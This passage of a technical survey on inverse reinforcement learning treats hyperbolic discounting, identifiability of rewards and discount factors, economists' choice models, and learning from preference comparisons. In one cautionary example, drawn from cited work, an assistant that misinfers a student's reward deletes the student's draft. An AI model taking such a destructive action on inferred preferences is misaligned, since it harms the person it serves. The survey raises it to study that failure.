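In the hiker and prize examples, the person had a fixed discount factor, and the learners assumed the wrong value for it. Many people may not have a fixed discount factor at all. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people and other animals discount hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounters' patience depends on how close a reward is, so their preferences can change while they carry out a plan.

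### Three ways to discount

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward t steps away. The exponential form is γ^t. The hyperbolic form is 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With a cut-off, rewards within n steps get full weight and later ones get none.

| Steps away | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
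| Cut-off, n = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. This person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because a day's wait cuts the value of the $110 to $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. As the dates approach, their preference switches when the $100 is nine days away.

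Exponential discounting never produces such a switch. When someone compares two rewards one step apart, only the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) matters. This ratio is γ at every delay for an exponential discounter, but for the hyperbolic discounter it is 1/2 today and 31/32 a month ahead. Preferences stay consistent only if the ratio is the same at every delay, which gives the exponential form d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ² and so on.

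Planning only a few steps ahead also causes reversals, but these can make the person more patient. Suppose someone looks two steps ahead and must choose between a pastry two steps away and a better dinner three steps away. They plan to buy the pastry. One step later, the dinner is only two steps away, so they take it into account and decide to walk on.

### Joining the gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, one step after another. Going home is worth 0. The person's discount function is d(t) = 1/(1+t). Before joining, they value the whole plan at

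−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so joining looks worthwhile. Once they have paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this change of mind. A resolute person sticks to the preferences they had at the start, so they join and exercise. A naive person doesn't foresee the change, so they join intending to exercise and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would pay and then go home, which is worth −1, so they never join.

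Under exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way. With these rewards, someone with a γ above about 0.59 would join and exercise, and anyone less patient would go home without paying, so nobody would pay and then leave. A learner that assumes exponential discounting must therefore treat the naive person's wasted fee as noise, or infer that they enjoy paying it or like leaving the gym as a member. It can more easily explain the sophisticated person as having little interest in fitness.

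Resolute people are awkward to model because they may act differently in the same place at different times. Suppose a place offers them a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later. If they start their outing there, they take the 2, because the 3 is worth only 1.5 to them. If they arrive after two steps, they still discount from the start of the outing, which makes the options worth 2/3 and 3/4, so they wait for the 3.

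Skalse and Abate turn all three types into Boltzmann-style models. At β = 1, the naive person joins 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time after joining. The sophisticated person joins 27% of the time. They do not say which model describes people best.

### Behaviour does not determine the best plan

Suppose the learner has the person's complete policy, the transition function, the discount function and the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated people, two rewards still produce the same behaviour exactly when their action values differ by an amount that depends only on the state, so the behaviour leaves one number undetermined in each state. This is a version of the ambiguity that shaping causes, but the alternative rewards have no simple formula, and the learner has to compute them backwards from the end of the episode.

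Here is an alternative reward for the gym:

| Action | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Join | −1 | 11 |
| Exercise | −16 | −40 |
| Go home after joining | 0 | −24 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the full plan is worth 1 in advance, but once the person has joined, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. A naive person therefore behaves the same way under either reward, and so does a sophisticated person. However, an assistant that plans for the person with an exponential discount factor of 0.9 would value joining and exercising at 8.9 under the true reward and −0.7 under the alternative, so it would enrol the person in the first case and send them home in the second.

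The main theorem generalises this example. It requires that every episode end within a fixed number of steps and that the person can influence whether they enter at least one state other than the final one. If the assistant's γ differs from the person's d(1), every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy at γ. For the person at the gym, d(1) is 0.5, so the theorem applies to every γ except 0.5.

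A companion theorem covers the remaining case, but only for some environments. In the proof, the person makes a single choice at the start and then walks down a corridor. The learner never observes them weighing one later reward against another, so if d(t) differs from γ^t at even one delay, the learner can't determine the best plan.

Skalse and Abate state both theorems for resolute people too, but their proof of the main theorem seems incomplete for them. The proof adds x to the reward for entering a state and subtracts x/d(1) from the reward for leaving it. These changes cancel for someone who weighs them by 1 and d(1). But a resolute person who reaches the choice at step t weighs them by d(t) and d(t+1), so under hyperbolic discounting the changes cancel only at t = 0.

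Like the theorem about wrong exponential discount factors, this one puts no limit on the size of the alternative rewards. In the gym example, the assistant's decision changes only if x is above about 11, which would mean that the person gets considerable pleasure from paying the fee. A learner could rule that out if it knew that people don't enjoy paying fees, but that knowledge would have to come from something other than the person's behaviour at the gym.

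### Inferring the bias along with the preferences

In practice, how a person discounts is unknown, so Evans and colleagues have the learner infer it together with the person's preferences. Their simulated agents may not discount at all, or may discount hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight. They may also have false beliefs about which places are open. The learner starts with uniform priors over the agent's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, type and noise level, and updates them with Bayes' rule.

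The agents walk through a small town to find a meal. A naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Each place gives some utility immediately and some one step later, so doughnuts can be tempting up close without being the better meal overall.

The learner infers from the naive agent's route that the agent either acts very randomly or is naive. If the agent is naive, it must value the café more than the doughnuts, because it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. The longer route is harder to interpret if there is also a closed noodle shop, because the agent may be avoiding temptation or may be heading for the noodle shop, believing it is open.

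In another test, the agent ended up with doughnuts on two outings and at the café on one. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A learner that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Modelling the bias therefore reversed the conclusion, though 0.59 is not much above 0.5. This probability also rises if the prior gives less weight to very random behaviour.

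Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two routes on a scale from 1 to 3. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the first route and avoiding temptation highest for the second. They had already seen two outings that suggested a preference for the café, and the researchers supplied the explanations, so this is a fairly easy test. It shows that people readily use temptation to explain behaviour, but nobody could check the explanations against a real person's values.

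### When a known bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the learner knows the bias.

Suppose a learner knows that the pastry is worth 3 and wants to find out whether dinner, three steps away, is worth 10 or 30. A person with γ = 0.9 walks past the bakery in both cases, so their choice doesn't help the learner. A person with γ = 0.5 values the dinner at 1.25 or 3.75, so they buy the pastry if dinner is worth 10 and walk on if it is worth 30. But if the two candidates were 2 and 10, the patient person's choice would show which was correct, while the impatient person would buy the pastry either way. Which person's choice is more informative depends on the rewards the learner is trying to tell apart.

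Chan and colleagues simulated eight biases by altering parts of the recursion that defines the optimal values. For short-sightedness, for example, they lowered the discount factor or stopped the calculation after a few steps. They tested the biases in 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions, where the learner had to choose among 64 possible rewards. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight biases were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, the exception being a distorted perception of gains and losses. The researchers chose the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, so the comparison shows that biased behaviour can be more informative, but many strengths made the inference worse.

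They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards. The driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead, and the learner knew how many. The probabilities below are geometric averages calculated from the published log losses. The last column comes from a separate method that estimates a single reward, where 1 means the estimate is proportional to the true reward.

| Steps ahead | Probability given to the true reward | Similarity of the estimated reward |
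|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

With four candidates, 25% accuracy is no better than guessing. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. A driver with a shorter horizon who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, though the off-road driving in this example is a reason to do so in a simulator.

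These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the learner had only a short list of candidate rewards. The theorem depends on alternatives that behaviour can never distinguish, and a short list may contain none of them.

The benefit also depends on having a reasonable model of the bias. When the learner in the random worlds treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In a gridworld, for instance, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small reward because the larger one is farther away than that. A learner that assumes they considered both infers that the small reward is nearly as good. The model doesn't have to be exact. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did a learner that confused a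 planning cut-off with a low discount factor.

### Why simplicity does not identify the bias

All these learners choose from a short list of kinds of bias that the researchers wrote in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without such a list. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the person's policy exactly and looks for planner-reward pairs that produce it.

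Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. For the person who joins the gym and then goes home, the possible explanations include these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Naive and hyperbolic | The person wants the benefits of exercise |
| Takes the best immediate reward | 1 for joining and for then going home, 0 for anything else |
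| Takes the worst immediate reward | −1 for joining and for then going home, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward | Nothing matters to the person |
| The reverse of the naive, hyperbolic planner | The true reward with every sign flipped |

More varied environments can remove much of the ambiguity that shaping causes, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they don't necessarily remove this one. They use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. The assistant can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

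The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward always recovers the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second, third and fourth explanations in the table consist of little more than the policy and a few instructions, so they are close to the minimum. The last one is about as simple as the first, because flipping all the signs takes little code.

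The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how serious each mistake is, which can't be inferred from the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that a person's judgement can change after they hear an argument.

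This last step is a conjecture. The measure also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that in any reasonable language the instructions for building the absurd pairs are short. Their argument about sign-flipping doesn't need the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were among the simplest, a learner relying on simplicity would have no good reason to prefer it to its exact opposite.

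### Assumptions that rule out the absurd explanations

People do infer each other's preferences and often agree, as the participants in the doughnut study did. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observing behaviour, about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. They call these normative assumptions. On this view, Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only agents that pursue their utilities in a few specified ways.

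Another proposal is to treat biases as the best use of limited computation, which would give the learner a principled prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make weaker assumptions. They warn that assuming a specific bias can backfire. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

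Their learner represents the planner as a neural network and trains it on demonstrations. They assume the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption doesn't rule out the sign-flipped explanation, so they add one of two others. In one version, the learner is given the person's reward in some tasks and uses those tasks to learn the planner. In the other, they assume the person is close to optimal, so they start training from a network that imitates an optimal planner.

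The tests used 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares and twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. Six kinds were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The learner had 8,000 demonstrations, 7,000 of them with known rewards in the first version, so feedback was far from sparse. Each score is the reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

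| Learner's model of the person | Average over all twelve | Naive | Naive with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal planner | 67.0 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adapts | 86.4 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Network that adapts without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
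| Exact planner, assumed to be nearly optimal | 71.9 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming a fixed model. Without either of the extra assumptions, the inferred reward was almost worthless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is small compared with what the learner loses by using a network instead of an exact planner. Their results support this only for demonstrators without noise. For the naive demonstrator, the exact planner scored 96.1 despite having the wrong model, probably because the demonstrator often ended up at the best square anyway. When the demonstrator acted noisily, the exact planner's score fell to 47.7, while the network trained on known rewards scored 98.5.

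They also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, the network without the near-optimal start predicted best, getting 72.4% of actions right, but planning with the reward it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of actions correctly, partly because several actions are often equally good, but planning with its inferred reward earned 98.1%. A designer who selected a method by predictive accuracy, even in new environments, would therefore have chosen the one that inferred a much worse reward.

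### Is impatience a mistake?

Even if a learner correctly infers that the person at the gym is naive, discounts hyperbolically and values the benefits at 30, those facts don't determine whether a helpful assistant should get them to exercise. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this kind of gap to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an ought from an is without further assumptions.

Evans and colleagues treat hyperbolic discounting as a deviation from what a person values. They give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. Shah and colleagues take a similar position when they score a reward by planning optimally with it, because the demonstrator's impatience then doesn't count toward the score.

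Revealed preference, an idea in economics that Armstrong and Mindermann trace to Paul Samuelson, supports the opposite view. If choices show what people prefer, the member who goes home prefers to go home. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but object that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Standard IRL is closer to Samuelson than to Evans and colleagues. It includes the discount factor in what the person is trying to maximise, so consistent impatience does not count as a mistake.

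Skalse and Abate don't take a side. They observe that once preferences change over time, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. For the gym, three standards are available, and they differ in how much the benefits must be worth before the person should exercise:

| Standard | Benefits must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| All rewards count in full, whenever they arrive | 17 |
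| The person's preferences before joining | 27 |
| The person's preferences once at the gym | 32 |

An assistant that is unsure which standard is right can still act if the benefits are worth less than 17 or more than 32, because the standards then agree. Between these values, the choice depends on what the person's supposed mistake is. If the benefits are worth 20, the person never wants to exercise, either before joining or afterwards, so an assistant that enrols them anyway is treating all their impatience as a mistake. If the benefits are worth 30, it only has to follow the person's earlier preferences over their later ones. That seems easier to defend, because the person did want to exercise at some point.

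Consistent preferences can also improve performance on an external measure. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compared game-playing agents that discount hyperbolically. An agent that adjusted its weights over time to keep its preferences consistent outscored an inconsistent one in 33 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 8%. Both agents knew how much time had passed, so this knowledge does not explain the difference. However, the comparison relies on the game's score, and which score to use for a person is the question in dispute.

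The reason a preference changes may matter more than the change itself. In an extension of its model of how people learn before making a decision, *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) judges welfare by the earlier preferences if the person gave in to temptation, and by the later ones if their circumstances changed, for example through illness or parenthood. A gym member who goes home because the sofa is appealing and one who goes home to a new baby behave identically at the gym. A learner that can observe the baby can distinguish the two cases, but it still needs the assumption that temptation discredits a preference and parenthood does not.

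Attempts at self-control can show that an agent's earlier preferences conflict with its later ones, as when it takes a longer route to avoid doughnuts and so restricts its own later choice. They don't show which preferences should take priority, because someone already outside the doughnut shop might go to just as much trouble to escape an earlier commitment.

The assistant could ask the person which preference to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Timing matters too, since the person at the gym would probably choose exercise if asked before joining and going home if asked afterwards. An assistant that defers to them therefore still depends on its designer's decision about when to ask.

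## Estimating the person's horizon together with the reward

An assistant must know how impatient someone is before it can decide how to treat their impatience. The learner can rarely infer this from one person's choices in one environment, because for every discount factor it tries, a reward such as R̂ reproduces the choices exactly. Economists proved a version of this result in the 1990s and have since worked out what extra information helps.

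### What economists add to the data

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to describe people who choose repeatedly and care about the future. Each option has a utility, which plays the role of the reward, plus a random part that the researcher can't see. Under the usual assumption about the random part, people choose by the same softmax rule as in maximum causal entropy IRL. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treat the two kinds of model together.

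Choice data alone can't identify a person's discount factor, a result that *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) attributes to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In a world with 100 states and four actions, for example, setting the utility of one action to zero in every state leaves 300 utilities to estimate from 300 independent choice frequencies. For each discount factor, exactly one set of utilities then fits the data, so all discount factors fit equally well. Researchers usually pick a plausible value such as 0.95.

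An exclusion restriction can narrow the possibilities. It is an assumption that something changes what a person can expect later without changing what they enjoy now. For example, customers of a petrol station may collect points toward a reward. Petrol is equally useful to them however many points they hold. If they buy more often as the reward gets closer, as Rossi (2018) observed, they must care about the future, and the size of the increase is evidence of how much they care.

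Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) made a similar argument about American drug insurance. Patients in their data paid 25% of drug costs while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who looks ahead and is close to the $2,510 limit late in the year cuts back before reaching it, while one who ignores the future cuts back only afterward.

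The same idea applies to a street with three bakeries. Suppose the person assigns a value of 10 to dinner and 3 to each pastry, has a discount factor of 0.9, and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. At each bakery, the log-odds that they walk on are then the value of walking on minus the value of the pastry.

| Steps to the restaurant | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of walking on | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 |
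| Log-odds of walking on | 4.29 | 5.10 | 6.00 |

The learner assumes that the pastries are equally good and that the first two stretches of the walk are equally pleasant. The log-odds at the first two bakeries then differ only because of what comes one step later, and the learner can measure that difference at the last two bakeries:

γ = (5.10 − 4.29) / (6.00 − 5.10) = 0.9

A learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.5 could still fit all three choices, but only by giving the first stretch a reward of 3.24 and the second a reward of 3.6. The restriction rules this out because it requires the two rewards to be equal. If the restriction is false, the estimate is wrong. For example, if the first stretch has a view worth 0.2 to the person, the log-odds at the first bakery rise to 4.49 and the estimated discount factor falls to 0.68.

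Even a correct restriction may be useless when feedback is sparse. This person walks past the bakeries between 98.6% and 99.8% of the time, and the estimate depends on small differences between these percentages. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 would take roughly 120,000 visits to each bakery, whereas simply assuming a value of 0.95 would be wrong by only 0.05.

### When one restriction is not enough

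Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a set of isolated values, but not always to one. In one of their examples, with three states and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, which correspond to horizons of roughly 1.5 and 20 steps. A person's reaction to the excluded variable depends on how much they care about the next step and on how much the variable changes that step's value. The change in value also depends on the discount factor, so a low discount factor can produce the same reaction as a high one if the change is larger.

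Only one discount factor fits in the bakery example because buying a pastry ends the outing. More generally, if repeating one particular action ρ times would erase the effect of the present choice on what happens later, at most ρ discount factors fit. A second exclusion restriction can rule out more of them, because the true discount factor must satisfy both. Restrictions also make the model testable, because some patterns of choices then fit no discount factor. Without a restriction, we could find utilities to fit any pattern.

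Researchers can also assume that the utilities follow a formula with a few parameters. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a result in which, under this kind of assumption, the data generally determine a single discount factor. However, Abbring and Daljord point out that this result depends on knowing how the random part of the utilities is distributed. With almost no assumptions about that distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 remains possible. IRL methods that assume softmax choice also rely on knowing this distribution.

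Inconsistent discounting adds another unknown. A common model of present bias weights a reward t steps away by bγ^t, where b is an extra penalty on every reward that is not immediate. One step before the end of a task, a person's choice depends on b and γ only through their product. A product of 0.63 could mean b = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, or no present bias (b = 1) and γ = 0.63. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore uses two exclusion restrictions, and the second brings in choices from an earlier step.

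### Several people who want the same thing

Yao and colleagues get the extra information from several experts, who they assume have the same reward function but different, unknown discount factors. In intensive care, for example, some doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. Yao and colleagues interpret the more aggressive approach as a sign of a lower discount factor, because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's condition.

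Treating the discount factors as extra unknowns in an existing method doesn't work well. Extending Ng and Russell's linear program by summing every expert's margins sometimes gives several experts the same discount factor. Two people with the same reward and discount factor can act differently only where they are indifferent between the actions, so this solution treats real differences between the experts as ties. Yao and colleagues first solve a separate linear program to find states where each expert's action can be strictly better than the alternatives. They then search for the reward and discount factors that maximize the smallest margin in those states, with an L1 penalty on the reward.

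Maximum causal entropy IRL has a different problem. When the discount factor is known, a learner can match an expert's feature totals by maximising the discounted log-probability of the expert's actions, which is easier to compute. Yao and colleagues prove that the two are no longer equivalent when the discount factors are unknown, and that the solution may not reproduce the experts' policies. One reason may be that log-probabilities are negative, so heavier discounting raises their total. For someone who chooses at random between two options at every step, the total is −6.9 at γ = 0.9 and −1.4 at γ = 0.5, although the model fits each choice equally well.

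Both of Yao and colleagues' algorithms therefore search on two levels. The outer level proposes a discount factor for each expert, and the inner level finds the best reward for those discount factors. With three experts, trying every combination in steps of 0.01 would mean solving about a million inner problems. Yao and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new combination based on earlier results. In their simplest test world, it needed at most 100 combinations.

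If the experts choose actions by the softmax rule, the learner can test each proposed set of discount factors with linear algebra. Each expert's probability of taking each action in each state gives one equation. With 100 states, four actions and three experts, there are 1,200 equations and 400 unknowns (100 rewards, plus 100 state values for each expert). If the equations have no solution, no reward explains all three experts' behavior at those discount factors. If they have a solution and their matrix has rank 399, exactly one reward explains the behavior, up to an added constant.

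A wrong proposal can still pass this test. With one expert, every discount factor passes, because Yao and colleagues define the reward on the state that an action leads to, and R̂ has this form. With several experts, a single reward has to make up for the errors in all their discount factors.

In Yao and colleagues' simplest world with two experts, every pair of discount factors they tried fitted the experts' behaviour with some reward. About 40% of those rewards generalised badly, with errors above 0.5 on new tasks. The patient and impatient people on the original street with one bakery show how different discount factors can fit the same choices. With their true discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the learner finds that dinner is worth 10 and the pastry 3. With 0.8 and 0.5, it finds values of 15.6 and 3.7, which reproduce both people's choices equally well.

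In each of the three test worlds, only the true discount factors fitted when there were three experts. The search moved in steps of 0.01, so it could have missed other combinations between those steps. Three people are not always enough. On the street with one bakery, a third person would add one equation but also one unknown discount factor. A second bakery with the same pastry would help more, because it would add an equation for each person but no unknowns.

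The linear-programming algorithm did not recover the true discount factors even with three experts. In the simplest world, it inferred values of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order. The learned reward still transferred well to similar tasks there, with an average error of 0.009. But the right order does not guarantee a good reward. In the street example, using the guesses of 0.8 and 0.5, which are also in the right order, overstates the value of dinner by more than half.

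Yao and colleagues assume that the learner knows every expert's policy exactly, so their results don't show how the method performs with few demonstrations. They also assume that the experts share a reward, and the estimated discount factors can be wrong if they don't. If a patient person with γ = 0.9 values the pastry at 9 instead of 3, they buy it 85% of the time, as often as the impatient person who values it at 3. A learner that assumed everyone had the same tastes would infer a discount factor of about 0.5 for the patient person.

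### Foresight that depends on the situation

A person's horizon may also change from moment to moment. Psychologists have found that people plan less far ahead under time pressure, and that they may stop considering a plan when it involves a large loss. Earlier work estimated a fixed horizon for each person. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, studied a ten-round game of trust between two players. Earlier analyses of the game considered players who planned only two rounds ahead, because longer plans took too much computation. A faster planning algorithm made longer horizons practical, so a learner could try to infer a player's horizon together with their dislike of unequal outcomes.

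In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the horizon vary with the situation. Their method, SC-AIRL, extends adversarial IRL and works in two stages. The first stage learns one reward for each person and several policies that share this reward but have different depths. A policy of depth h learns from the rewards of at most h steps, and a separate network, the critic, estimates the value of everything later. The second stage freezes the reward and the policies and trains a router, a small network that gives each depth a probability in each state. The model's prediction is the mixture of the policies, weighted by these probabilities.

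The depth controls how much a policy relies on rewards collected in simulation rather than on the critic's imperfect estimates. Kim, Jeong and colleagues note that with a perfect critic, every depth would give the same evaluation of an action on average. The depth is not quite a planning horizon, because the critic estimates what happens after step h, and the discount factor is 0.99 at every depth.

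They tested the method on 52 people steering a figure across roads and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving simulator. Most people completed dozens of episodes and some completed more than a hundred, so feedback was not sparse. The table gives the share of actions each model predicted correctly on road maps or traffic scenarios kept out of training.

| Model | Crossing roads | Driving |
|---|---|---|
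| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, with fixed weights in each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL predicted better than standard adversarial IRL in both tasks. Using a single limited depth accounted for most of the improvement in the road-crossing task, but letting the weights change with the state mattered more in the driving task. Limiting the depth contributed little to driving predictions, where a single depth reached 0.654 and the standard method reached 0.644 without its shaping term.

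The router may improve predictions for reasons unrelated to foresight, because the researchers train it directly on people's recorded actions and it can combine four policies in whatever way fits those actions best. In one training run on the driving data, the router predicted 72.0% of actions correctly, compared with 68.8% for equal weights on the same policies. State-dependent weights therefore help, but they need not correspond to how far ahead the driver was looking.

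Behaviour cloning, which infers no reward or horizon, predicted actions best in both tasks. In the driving task, people left their speed and lane unchanged in 79.4% of the held-out steps, so a model that always predicted no change would have matched behaviour cloning and beaten SC-AIRL. A designer who only wanted to predict the next action would have no reason to infer a horizon here.

### Did modelling foresight change the reward?

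Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that the rewards learned by SC-AIRL and standard adversarial IRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing roads and 0.86 for driving. Rewards from separate runs of SC-AIRL were only slightly more correlated, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Modelling foresight therefore seems to have changed the inferred reward very little. The comparison can't show whether either reward is right, since both could be wrong in the same way. The researchers don't treat their reward as the person's true reward or try to transfer it to environments that work differently.

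They also tested whether the inferred depth was related to personality. In the crossing task, people whose depth varied more reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for task performance. In the driving task, people who reported more impulsive behaviour had a larger increase in depth near other cars, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same control. But this measure of depth was unreliable, because separate training runs on the same drivers agreed poorly, with values of only 0.17 to 0.28. The correlation with impulsivity therefore needs to be repeated with new drivers before anyone relies on it.

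The estimates also depend on the candidate depths the designer chooses. When the researchers replaced depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, people's average depths under the two sets correlated at 0.69. The method could therefore preserve much of the ranking between people, but an estimate of five steps means little on its own.

### The horizon that predicts best

A designer may choose the effective horizon γ̂ to predict behaviour well or to match the person's own horizon γ0. Cross-validation does the first, and it can select a value other than γ0 even with unlimited data. Suppose the person with γ0 = 0.9 enjoys the view on the first stretch of the street, but the learner assumes that walking has no reward. The learner can fit their choices at all three bakeries perfectly with γ̂ = 0.68, a dinner worth 4.1 and a pastry worth −3.2. It can't fit them perfectly at γ̂ = 0.9,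 so with enough data cross-validation would select 0.68. This value is better for imitating the person on that street, but an assistant that used the inferred rewards would never bring them a pastry, even though they enjoy pastries.

With few demonstrations, a shorter horizon may also predict better because it reduces overfitting, and better prediction for this reason is not evidence that the person is impatient. When R̂ fits equally well at every horizon, the best-scoring horizon is arbitrary.

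SC-AIRL gives a practical example of the conflict. The researchers chose how long to train the router partly by how consistently its depth measures ranked people across runs. When they instead stopped training once validation predictions stopped improving, the router predicted held-out road crossings better, but the correlation between depth and anxiety disappeared.

If an assistant will use the reward in new situations, the learner can keep several combinations of discount factor and reward that fit the data, and look for a choice for which they give different predictions. At the original bakery, three steps from the restaurant, the learner can't tell whether the patient person has γ = 0.9 with a dinner worth 10 and a pastry worth 3, or γ = 0.8 with values of 15.6 and 3.7. At a bakery with the same pastry eight steps from the restaurant, the person would walk on 79% of the time under the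 first explanation and only 25% under the second. Observing the person there for a few evenings would distinguish the two explanations better than any number of evenings at the original bakery.

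## Comparisons and ratings of short stretches of behaviour

Waiting for people to make a choice that reveals a particular value is slow. A learner can instead show people short stretches of behaviour and ask them to compare or rate them. This also works for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. What the learner infers depends on how far ahead the judges look and how far ahead it assumes they look.

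### Comparing two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing agents and simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips they preferred. The learner assumes that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(sum of rewards in clip 1) / [exp(sum of rewards in clip 1) + exp(sum of rewards in clip 2)]

and looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that works much like chess ratings. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes it as the common choice.

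The formula gives full weight to every reward inside the clip and none to rewards after it. Christiano and colleagues note that leaving out discounting amounts to assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip, and that a learner could also infer the judge's discount function. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a discount factor in the sum, but it compares whole trajectories, so there are no later rewards to leave out.

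A learner that ignores what happens after a clip ends can reverse the meaning of a judge's answer. Suppose a judge sees two one-step clips that start at the bakery. In one, a person buys a pastry worth 3. In the other, they walk on, earning nothing yet. A judge who counted only the rewards in the clips would prefer the pastry 95% of the time. A judge who knows that the walk leads to dinner would value walking on at 7.29 and prefer it 98.6% of the time. If the learner applies the formula to this second judge's answers and knows what the pastry is worth, it concludes that the step itself is worth 7.29. This is the hiker's problem with a learner whose effective horizon is a single step.

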